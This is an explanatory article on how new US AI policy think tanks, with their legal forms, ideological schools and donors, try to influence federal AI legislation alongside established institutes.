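# How new policy think tanks influence US AI legislation and compete with established institutes

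## What is a policy think tank, and at what points can one affect a bill?

A think tank is a standing organisation that produces research and advice on public policy for lawmakers and the public. Some of the best known US think tanks, such as the Brookings Institution and RAND, have advised the federal government for generations. Since about 2022, dozens of new groups have joined the debate in Washington over how to regulate artificial intelligence. These newcomers, founded in 2020 or later and working mainly on AI or emerging technology, compete for lawmakers' attention with established institutes: RAND, Brookings, the defence-focused Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the free-market R Street Institute. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019, falls between the two groups.

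Many of the new groups get money from donors with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members look for ways to do the most good per dollar or hour. Part of the movement prioritizes preventing catastrophe from AI. Its main grant-maker in this field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of Coefficient Giving's funding comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Other new groups get support from technology investors, free-market donors or the populist right.

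Many of their arguments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so bills usually define these models by the computing power used to train them or by the size of the developer. The threshold determines which companies the law covers.

A second dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can void a state's AI statute. Preemption could affect many state laws, since legislators in 48 states introduced at least 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

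The groups also disagree about export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods to certain countries or buyers. In this debate, the goods are advanced AI chips and the country is usually China. The Commerce Department writes most of these rules, under powers that Congress gave it and can widen or narrow.

### Think tanks and their neighbours

Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, use a definition from a long-running research programme on think tanks. It covers organisations that generate policy research, analysis and advice, and that work "as permanent bodies, not ad-hoc commissions". The definition depends on an institution's purpose, so it excludes universities, which exist to teach and grant degrees. But it includes affiliated bodies as well as independent ones, so a university centre whose whole job is policy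 research, such as CSET, can count as a think tank.

Clients pay a lobbying firm to pursue their goals. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, defines such a firm as a person or company with at least one lobbyist who works for an outside client. A trade association represents its member companies and can keep its tax exemption even if all it does is lobby for them. A think tank chooses its own positions, at least formally, though its donors may share or shape them.

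These categories overlap in practice, since a think tank can employ lobbyists and a trade association can publish research. An organisation's tax status is a better guide than its name to what it is allowed to do for or against a bill.

### Legal forms and what they disclose

Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts, but the charities must stay out of election campaigns entirely and may lobby only to a limited extent. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Chung, 2024), describes lobbying as contacting legislators, or urging the public to contact them, for or against legislation. Testifying at a committee's official request, doing nonpartisan research and approaching an executive agency about something other than legislation generally do not count. A charity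 can therefore publish a nonpartisan study of chip smuggling, testify about it by invitation and press the Commerce Department to change a licensing rule without using any of its lobbying allowance.

How large is the allowance? By default the law says only that lobbying may be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. The IRS, the federal tax agency, judges that case by case, weighing staff and volunteer time as well as money, and a charity that goes too far can lose its exemption. Charities other than churches and private foundations can opt for fixed limits instead, which the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out as a sliding scale:

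- 20% of the first $500,000 of the charity's spending on its exempt purpose
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of everything above $1.5 million, up to a ceiling of $1 million in lobbying a year

On this scale, a small new group can spend a much larger share of its budget on lobbying than a large established one. A group that spends $2 million a year could put $250,000 into lobbying, or 12.5% of its budget, while an institute that spends $100 million could put in $1 million, or 1%. At most a quarter of the lobbying limit can go to appeals to the general public. Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities have opted in, so most remain under the vaguer rule, and a cautious lawyer may advise them to lobby well below what it might allow.

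These limits do not apply to an advocacy group under section 501(c)(4). It may lobby as much as it likes in pursuit of its purpose, and it may spend on elections so long as that is not its primary activity. However, donors generally cannot deduct their gifts.

A super PAC is a committee that exists to spend on elections. The FEC, the federal election regulator, explains in *Registering as a Super PAC* that such a committee may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must register within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a year.

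| Form | Lobbying | Election spending | Deductible gifts? | Who learns the donors' names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Limited | None | Yes | The IRS, but not the public |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Yes, but not as the primary activity | Generally no | Usually neither the IRS nor the public; some election spending triggers disclosure |
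| 501(c)(6) trade association | Unlimited, if it serves the association's purpose | Yes, but not as the primary activity | Dues may be a business expense, minus the share spent on lobbying | As for a 501(c)(4) |
| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited, but independent of candidates | No | The public, through FEC reports |

One organisation often runs two or three legal entities because no single form offers everything. The charity takes tax-deductible gifts, employs the researchers and sends witnesses to hearings. An affiliated 501(c)(4) advocacy group endorses bills and asks lawmakers to vote for them. A super PAC can make helping to elect allies its main activity, which the advocacy group cannot. The entities must keep their money separate. Chung notes that a charity's gift to a body that lobbies can count as lobbying, and a charity may not set up a separate political fund to get around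 its ban on campaigning.

The law requires little public disclosure of donors from think tanks of either kind. A public charity gives the IRS the names of its large donors, generally those who gave at least $5,000 in a year, but the IRS blacks out the names before releasing the form. A 501(c)(4) reports the amounts but keeps the names in its own files. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on what institutes choose to publish and on foundations' grant lists.

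Super PACs name their donors, but the named donor may be another organisation, and the original source of the money can stay hidden, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* described in 2016. Critics, including the Campaign Legal Center in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), call groups that spend on elections without revealing their funders "dark money". A 501(c)(4) that pays for an advertisement for or against a candidate must report to the FEC. The commission narrowed the gap in 2022 by striking out a rule that had limited disclosure to donors who gave for that particular advertisement, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Commissioners Issue New Guidance on Donor Disclosure* (2022).

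Lobbying registration falls under a different law with a different test. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, people are lobbyists if they are paid, make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of the time they work for a client on lobbying over any three months. An organisation that employs a lobbyist must register once its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 a quarter, and must then file quarterly reports. Under their guidance, if an employee spends a quarter of her time on a legislative issue but telephones only one congressman, her employer need not register until she makes a second contact. A think tank can also stay off the register by spreading its briefings over many researchers, none of whom reaches 20%, so the absence of a filing is weak evidence that a group does not try to influence bills.

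### From idea to law

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, but the idea can come from anyone. The member's staff turn it into a proposal, usually with help from the nonpartisan attorneys in their chamber's Legislative Counsel office. At this stage an outside group can offer text, such as a definition of "frontier model", a reporting duty, or a whole draft. This is probably the easiest time to affect a bill, because nobody has yet taken a public position on the wording.

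Before introducing a bill, the sponsor looks for co-sponsors, ideally from both parties. A think tank can help at this stage by giving members political cover, which is public support that helps them defend a position against critics on their own side. An endorsement from a conservative institute helps a nervous Republican more than one from a progressive institute, and the reverse is true for a Democrat. Once introduced, the bill goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject.

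Most bills stop in committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue in detail, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), and the chair decides which ones get attention. A group that wants a bill to advance has to persuade the chair or the chair's staff. If the chair holds a hearing, invited witnesses submit written statements, speak briefly and answer questions. Groups can offer an expert as a witness, send evidence and suggest questions for members to ask. A hearing also puts an issue in front of the press. But hearings are optional, and committee staff do much of their assessment in informal briefings that leave no public transcript.

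The markup is the formal step that counts. At this meeting, the committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Outside groups can supply amendments, with a page of argument for each. They can also lose much of the language they got into the bill, because the chair chooses the text that goes before the committee, which may be a new draft, and an amendment can replace every word of the original. A group's language in a bill as introduced is therefore weak evidence of what the law will contain.

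The two chambers have different floor procedures. The House uses a fast procedure to pass most of the bills it takes up. This procedure allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. For other bills, the majority party's leaders largely control the terms of debate. In the Senate, ending debate on most questions usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, and a single objection can block the quicker route of unanimous consent. Both chambers must then agree on identical text, which becomes law if the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. By this stage an outside group mostly helps legislators justify their votes, by supplying joint letters, opinion articles, vote recommendations, and allies from the other party.

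### Why AI measures travel in larger bills

Because a bill can be stopped at so many points, a new law on a contested subject needs broad agreement or a great deal of leadership time, and AI regulation has seldom had either. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted measure as of 3 August 2026: the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The list is selective and leaves out a route that is very important here.

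That route is the defence authorisation act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year. Members who could never win floor time for a small bill try to attach it to this large one. The Senate makes this easier because amendments there usually don't have to concern the subject of the bill, whereas House amendments normally do unless the House waives the rule. A count of stand-alone bills therefore misses some federal AI law. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, for example, reports that Congress had made little progress on regulating AI, yet it passed a defence act for 2026 with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI systems.

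An outside group can try to get a few paragraphs attached to a bill that will pass anyway, so that it doesn't have to help win 60 senators for its own proposal. It then has to keep the paragraphs in the bill while a small number of committee and party leaders settle the final version. Opponents need only persuade those same leaders to take the paragraphs out.

### Why congressional offices lean on outsiders

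Committee staffs are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, according to *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee. Expertise at the three agencies that support Congress with research, audits and budget estimates has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, was arguing for new tools to gather public input and had reason to stress the shortage, but congressional staff had complained of it years earlier. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81% of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise very important, and 24% were very satisfied with their access.

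Congress particularly lacks in-house expertise on technology. From 1972 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports in 23 years under a board of legislators from both parties. Congress closed the office, which then cost $22 million a year, during a Republican drive for smaller government in the 1990s. Since 2019, a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has taken over part of the work and grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

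Samuel Hammond works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff in AI policy. He told Transformer that a staffer who asks for help typically has a boss who "wants to do something on AI" and has given no further instructions. Hammond's think tank benefits from that demand, as do AI companies, which brief the same offices. Across all subjects, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million.

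Congress may not have to depend on outsiders. Kosar sees privately funded technology fellowships as broadly useful but asks why Congress relies on others for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, estimates that a new technology office would cost close to $100 million a year, a tiny sum in the federal budget. The obstacle is political. Kosar says that voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff and that few members want to campaign for more.

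## Which new groups entered AI policy, and what ideas did they bring?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year AI was one of the most discussed topics in Congress. New groups soon appeared to advise congressional offices that had little AI expertise. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, a report for the news site Semafor, described several well-funded groups, most of them tied to effective altruism. They included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). All four are still active in late 2026, and groups with quite different ideas have since entered AI policy.

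The origin of a group's ideas is a better guide to its position on AI than party is. A former Democratic congressman and a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement both lead groups that want government safeguards on AI, though they reached that position in different ways. Most of the groups draw on effective altruism and concern about superintelligence, on the progress or abundance movement, on free-market and accelerationist thought, or on populist conservatism.

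### Effective altruism and concern about superintelligence

Effective altruists at first focused on global poverty, animal welfare and infectious disease. In the years before 2023, they gave more attention to humanity's long-term future, especially superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Their argument starts from the observation that models improve as companies train them with more computing power. Daniel Colson, the founder of AIPI, asked Semafor in 2023, "What happens when you take GPT-4 and scale it up by a billion?" A system that powerful might help someone build a biological weapon, or its developers might lose control of it. Because the damage could be enormous and permanent, the argument goes, even a small probability justifies a large effort to reduce it. Competing companies have little incentive to slow down, so the government has to act, preferably before the dangerous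 systems exist. Effective altruists also look for problems that few people work on, since an extra dollar achieves more there. The Center for AI Safety describes its field as "remarkably neglected, outpaced by the rapid rate of AI development".

Critics dispute the premise that AI might kill humanity. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it "preposterous" in 2023. Matsakis complained more narrowly that the new groups belonged to one ideological tradition and that lawmakers would also need advice from outside it.

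ARI's founders chose a wider range of issues from the start. Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company with his father and had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard, set up ARI in late 2023 with Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. At first Gastfriend funded it alone, but foundations, including Coefficient Giving, now support it too. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024), which accompanied the public launch in March 2024, gave the group three areas of work: current harms such as algorithmic bias, national security, and "emerging risks" from systems whose abilities improve quickly. Only the last is particular to people who worry about superintelligence. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists ten principles, including maintaining America's lead and avoiding regulatory capture, in which an industry comes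 to control its own regulators.

ARI is a 501(c)(4) advocacy group. By 2025 it had the biggest team of any group doing this work, according to a former employee of the now-closed Center for AI Policy (*And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, 2025). In March 2026 Carson testified at a Senate hearing on Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. He asked whether Congress would repeat with AI the mistakes it had made with platforms (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026).

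In September 2026, ARI began building a state-level arm. Rocco announced in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative* that ARI planned to hire a dozen staff to work on AI policy in all 50 states, starting with two. Carson said ARI was expanding because industry groups were already "investing heavily and moving fast" in state capitals. Congress may limit what states can regulate, however. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing certain duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, as Route Fifty explained in *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*.

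The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a more conventional think tank. It grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research charity with EA ties, and began publishing in September 2023. It still operates under that charity's 501(c)(3) status and answers to its board. In its founding statement, IAPS promised to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and one of its first three teams studied how to set up an agency to regulate it. In its current self-description, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, IAPS puts national security and competition with China at the centre and also promises to "protect innovation". Its listed focus areas include cyber defence and the enforcement of chip export controls, but no longer a new regulator. The change probably reflects what a Republican administration will listen to, though it also fits the group's early interest in chips.

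Its leaders have changed too. Jenny Marron, who previously worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, became executive director. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder, moved to a strategy role and is now head of policy at the AI Policy Network, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Colson, who also founded the AI Policy Network, launched the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in August 2023, after starting a cryptocurrency company. By October its staff had met two dozen lawmakers. AIPI mainly produces opinion polls. It holds that AI policy "must reflect the will of the people", and its polls also give legislators evidence that voters support regulation. Colson had once helped run a project to create effective altruism student groups at every college, but by 2023 he was keeping his distance from the movement, which had suffered badly when police arrested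 Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its biggest donors, for fraud.

AIPI and the AI Policy Network divide their work by tax status. AIPI is a 501(c)(3) with a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, according to its appeal on the funding site Manifund, while the network is a 501(c)(4) that has lobbied Congress since early 2024. The network's president, Mark Beall, was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. He has briefed the House Democratic Caucus on superintelligence, a word many advocates avoid in front of politicians.

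Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2022. It does technical research and helps build the field, and is best known for a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS registered its first federal lobbyist that autumn. Its advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, has recently put much of its effort into combating chip smuggling. In March 2026 the fund endorsed the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. IAPS, the AI Policy Network and the CAIS Action Fund all now frame much of their case in terms of national security, which has supporters in both parties.

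The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) made bolder demands. It wanted Congress to create a licensing system for the most advanced models, with independent auditors, security requirements for hardware and emergency powers for the government. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last regular issue of CAIP's newsletter, Kraus announced that the group was shutting down for lack of funding. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported the closure in early June 2025.

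According to a former employee, CAIP ran out of money partly because it hired too fast and put people in jobs that did not suit them. Disagreements about direction also contributed to the early departure of two founding staff. Funders had set a very high bar for advocacy, since a failed research project mostly wastes its grant, whereas clumsy lobbying can make an issue partisan or help lock in a bad law. The former employee was at first inclined to blame funders, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew them. This makes the account more believable, because a former employee had good reason to blame the funders instead. The closure is therefore weak evidence that donors reject strict regulation, but it left a gap in advocacy. In September 2025, the former employee could find no other advocacy group that was drafting comparably strong legislation and openly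 saying that its purpose was to prevent catastrophe.

Other groups close to this school focus less on Congress. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, while still at school, as a youth campaign against biased algorithms, so its roots are in civil rights activism rather than effective altruism. It later co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Secure AI Project concentrates on state bills and co-sponsored SB 53, the California law that followed. PauseAI US, which has more than 15 local groups, asks for much more than most of the Washington groups do. It wants a global treaty banning the development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities until people know how to keep it safe.

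### Progress and abundance

Members of the progress movement believe that scientific and economic progress has been slower than it could be and that better policy can speed it up. "Abundance" is a related idea, popular among centre-left and libertarian writers, that governments should remove obstacles to building housing, energy supply and infrastructure. Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp founded the Institute for Progress on these ideas in 2022. It works on AI, high-skilled immigration and how the government funds science.

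People in this school think AI could greatly accelerate discovery, and that the main question is whether public institutions are competent enough to use it well and handle its dangers. Watney wrote that AI will require "wise, capable institutions", many of which do not exist yet. Staff with this outlook are likely to ask for better-equipped agencies, more technical talent in government and more research, whereas CAIP asked for a licence requirement.

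People who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic have reason to distrust a programme for speeding up technology. Watney replies that "good outcomes are correlated", because policy on AI, housing, energy and science all depends on the same institutional competence. This is plausible for well-run agencies in general, but less convincing for decisions such as whether to delay a powerful model, where speed and caution directly conflict.

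The two schools have nevertheless grown closer. Coefficient Giving, the most important grant-maker for the superintelligence school, has put Caleb Watney, a founder of a progress think tank, in charge of its US AI policy work. Its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) reported in July that he would also oversee its Abundance & Growth Fund. Watney had previously worked at R Street and at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University.

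### Free markets and accelerationism

Accelerationists believe that faster technological development is the best way to improve human lives, and that delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a cure. Free-market advocates reach similar conclusions by arguing that regulators cannot know in advance how people will use a new technology, and that complicated rules protect large companies from small competitors. Both camps would mostly apply existing laws to AI and add new ones only for harms that those laws do not cover.

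The Alliance for the Future, which started in 2024 with the writer Brian Chau as executive director, combines the two arguments. In July 2025 the Senate removed from a budget bill a provision that would have overridden state AI laws. The alliance responded with *After Reconciliation*, which argues for preemption. It argues that AI is not a local technology, because a company in Massachusetts might refine a model that another company trained in Ohio, for customers in Arizona. According to the alliance, large firms can afford to comply with 50 sets of rules, but start-ups and nonprofit laboratories cannot, so separate state regulation will lead to fewer developers and slower progress in medicine and defence. The alliance adds that, under the provision, states could still have enforced general laws on safety, privacy and child protection.

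This argument has a serious gap, because the provision would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones. The alliance says it wants a national framework with "baseline standards", but its statement gives far more detail about what states should not do than about what the federal government should require. It also compares AI with aviation and nuclear research, where nobody expects each state to set its own standards. Those are among the most heavily regulated activities in the country, so the comparison supports a single regulator much better than it supports light regulation.

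Supporters of state laws also deny that a patchwork exists. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) argued that Illinois had built on California's and New York's efforts, so that a few states were in effect setting a national standard. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for such laws. The three similar statutes are some evidence for that view, but the other 47 states could still act differently.

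The Abundance Institute, which opened in 2024, belongs with the free-market groups despite its name. According to the Federalist Society, its head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, was chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and worked at Stand Together, the philanthropic network of the libertarian businessman Charles Koch. Chilson accepts some government role. The Commerce Department made voluntary agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind to test their models before release. Chilson welcomed the idea because the government may know things about foreign adversaries that the companies do not, according to remarks reproduced on Encode's press page.

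A newer group, Build American AI, has more money and does less research. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its launch as a nonprofit offshoot of the industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future. The group pays for advertisements calling for federal regulation in place of differing state rules. The industry therefore says it supports federal regulation, although its critics often describe its position as opposition to any regulation.

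### Populist conservatism

Populist conservatives distrust the people building AI as much as the technology itself. In their account, a small unelected elite that silenced conservatives on social media now wants to experiment on the public, take workers' jobs and put chatbots between parents and children. Some of the objection is religious. Fortune (2026) reported that many Christians see AI as a kind of "false god". None of these views requires worrying about superintelligence, but like that worry, they lead to demands for government control of the companies.

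Two groups make this case to Republicans, but they draw their ideas from different sources. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, heads the Alliance for Secure AI, which officially launched the same week that CAIP's closure became news. The alliance calls itself bipartisan. Steinhauser's background helps it reach conservatives, but its central worry is not a populist one. Knapp wrote on its behalf that delay threatens "humanity itself", which is the superintelligence school's argument, and urged Congress to pass a federal framework without waiting to resolve the dispute over preemption.

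The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced the history of Humans First, which grew out of a CAIS project and got its early funding from Open Philanthropy. (MAGA, or "Make America Great Again", is President Trump's political movement.) In March 2026 the group held a meeting in a New York church hall to unite left and right. An associate of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, took part, and one of the organisers had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. A month later the group relaunched as a movement of "grassroots conservatives" led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped to organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer said that the cross-party version was a great idea in theory but that left and right "operate in completely different ways".

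On 18 May 2026, Humans First published an open letter to Trump with more than 60 signers, most of them his allies. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) named Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser among them, and The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also named Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an older AI safety organisation. The signers asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. Like the Alliance for the Future, they compared AI to aviation and nuclear technology, but they concluded that the government should certify AI before anyone uses it.

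The request went against the dominant White House view that the United States would win the AI race by regulating lightly and striking down most state AI laws. Even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. Four days after the letter appeared, Fortune reported that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI. The administration had issued an order on advanced AI by August, but that alone is not evidence that the letter had any effect.

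Some Trump supporters call Humans First "astroturf", a wealthy interest's campaign presented as a popular movement. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, said someone had changed "the wrapper on a product". The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, accused effective altruists in general of hiring Republican lobbyists for cover. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given CAIS nothing for several years, that Humans First had taken no money from him, and that it had become independent before she joined. She said stories of children manipulated by chatbots had brought her to the issue.

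She did not dispute the group's origin. But early EA funding does not show that effective altruists still direct the group, and the critics in the Examiner's report offered no evidence that they do. The constituency that Kremer claims to represent is also real. Conservative hostility to AI predates the group, since Bannon had already been warning about job losses for more than a year. In a Future of Life Institute poll from the week of the letter, 79% of Republican voters supported government safety testing before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, so a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university research centre, is a better guide. It found in early 2026 that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

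Conservatives outside these two groups also depart from the free-market position when China is involved. In *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, Chalfant (2026) reported in August that American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action had asked House leaders to pass three bills limiting China's access to AI chips and the equipment for making them.

### A new effort among Democrats

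Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and former engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act, his state's law on frontier models. In 2026 he lost a primary for Congress after Leading the Future spent more than $7.6 million against him. On 15 September he launched a nonprofit, Who Decides, with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers. Who Decides had $10 million at launch and hopes to raise another $20 million in 2027 to reach its $30 million target, according to Gioino (2026) in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*.

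Bores wants to bring together the advocacy organisations that Democrats already trust and help them develop their own AI agendas above "a shared floor". The work will focus on 11 battleground states. He told Fortune that voters have settled opinions on issues such as Medicare, but that on AI "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs". He is open to Republicans, but only Democrats had contacted him by the launch, including 16 members of Congress in the preceding week.

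Who Decides does not belong clearly to any of the schools. Bores comes from the campaign for frontier safety laws, but the coalition of 55 organisations behind the RAISE Act also included people mainly concerned about chatbots in schools. He describes the law's opponents as a small part of Silicon Valley that wants no AI regulation. That may be true of some, but the Alliance for the Future and Build American AI both say they want federal rules.

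| Group | Started | Legal form | School | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | 2020 | 501(c)(4) | Civil rights activism, later AI safety | Safety laws, state and federal |
| Institute for Progress | 2022 | 501(c)(3) | Progress | More capable institutions for science and AI |
| CAIS and its Action Fund | 2022 | 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) | Superintelligence | Less catastrophic risk; tracking of exported chips |
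| ARI | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Superintelligence, with a wider agenda | Safeguards against present and future harms |
| IAPS | 2023 | Part of a 501(c)(3) | Superintelligence | Stronger AI security and chip controls |
| AIPI and AI Policy Network | 2023 | 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) | Superintelligence | Federal preparation for superintelligence |
| CAIP | 2023 (closed 2025) | 501(c)(4) | Superintelligence | Licences for the most advanced models |
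| Alliance for the Future | 2024 | Nonprofit | Accelerationist and free-market | A national framework that overrides state AI laws |
| Abundance Institute | 2024 | 501(c)(3) | Free-market | Few new rules |
| Alliance for Secure AI | 2025 | Nonprofit | Superintelligence, with conservative leadership | A federal safety law, without waiting for a deal on preemption |
| Build American AI | 2025 | Nonprofit with undisclosed donors | Free-market, industry-backed | Federal rules in place of state ones |
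| Humans First | 2026 | Advocacy group | Populist | Government approval before release |
| Who Decides | 2026 | Nonprofit | Mixed | A shared AI agenda for Democrats |

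## Who pays for the groups, and does the money shape what they say?

Coefficient Giving is the main donor to the new groups that worry about superintelligence. It publishes its grants, so outsiders can trace much of the money. By October 2023, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it had spent more than $330 million on risks from AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later put the donor's spending on building up AI safety research at more than $580 million, including $30 million in 2017 for OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory.

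Most of Coefficient's money goes to causes other than AI policy, so its total giving is a poor measure of its AI policy funding. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that it had given away $7 billion and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. About half of the 2026 total is for global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

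Coefficient's known grants to new policy groups are modest by comparison. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it recommended $3 million over two years for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and gave Rethink Priorities $2.7 million for the AI governance work that grew into the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In November 2025, Redwood Research, a technical group that studies how to control AI systems, received a single grant of $36 million, more than six times those two grants combined. Coefficient has also funded older institutes, including RAND and CSET.

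ARI's grant was for general support, so ARI decides how to spend it. This kind of grant gives the donor little say over any particular paper or endorsement. But ARI's runs out after two years, so the group has a reason to keep the donor satisfied.

Eric Gastfriend at first funded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) alone, but the group no longer depends on one source. It now lists as donors Coefficient, the Omidyar Network (the philanthropy of eBay's founder), Inclusive Abundance Action (an advocacy group from the abundance movement) and several individuals, including both of ARI's founders and the software entrepreneur Steve Newman. ARI refuses money from for-profit companies and foreign entities, and says it operates independently of its donors. It does not list the amounts they gave, so readers cannot tell how much of the budget comes from Coefficient.

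IAPS's funding is harder to trace because IAPS is a project inside Rethink Priorities. Charities report income and spending to the IRS every year on Form 990, but the form covers the whole organisation, and Rethink Priorities also works on subjects unrelated to AI.

### Wealth from Anthropic shares

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient's money, also invested in Anthropic. They moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). The transfer weakens the claim that they support AI rules to enrich themselves, but some conflict of interest remains because the vehicle will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, so the stake is probably worth far more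 than $500 million if the vehicle has kept it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also has personal ties to Anthropic. He joined the company and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei (Fortune, 2025). Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had invested $500 million in Anthropic. That stake was sold for $884 million in 2024 to repay FTX's customers, so it no longer funds anyone's advocacy.

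Much larger sums may follow from Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, described three sources:

- Anthropic put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing, into a company-owned Public Benefit Fund.
- Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, which Anthropic would match with roughly $53 billion more (both at $95 a share, somewhat above the price a few days later).
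- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their own holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Little of the Anthropic money has reached anyone yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders must wait up to a year. Employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, so some donations may have come sooner. But most of the money cannot have influenced what the new groups have said so far, except where groups adjusted their views in the hope of getting some.

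Anthropic promised in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The shares could still fund think tanks, since nonpartisan research generally does not count as lobbying. The promise also does not cover private giving by employees or co-founders.

Many of those donors will want advice, and the likely advisers are already central to the field. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, named Coefficient, which invites donors who give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Longview Philanthropy, which offers similar services. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, as the article disclosed. If most employees take their advice, the many new donors will add few new opinions about whom to fund.

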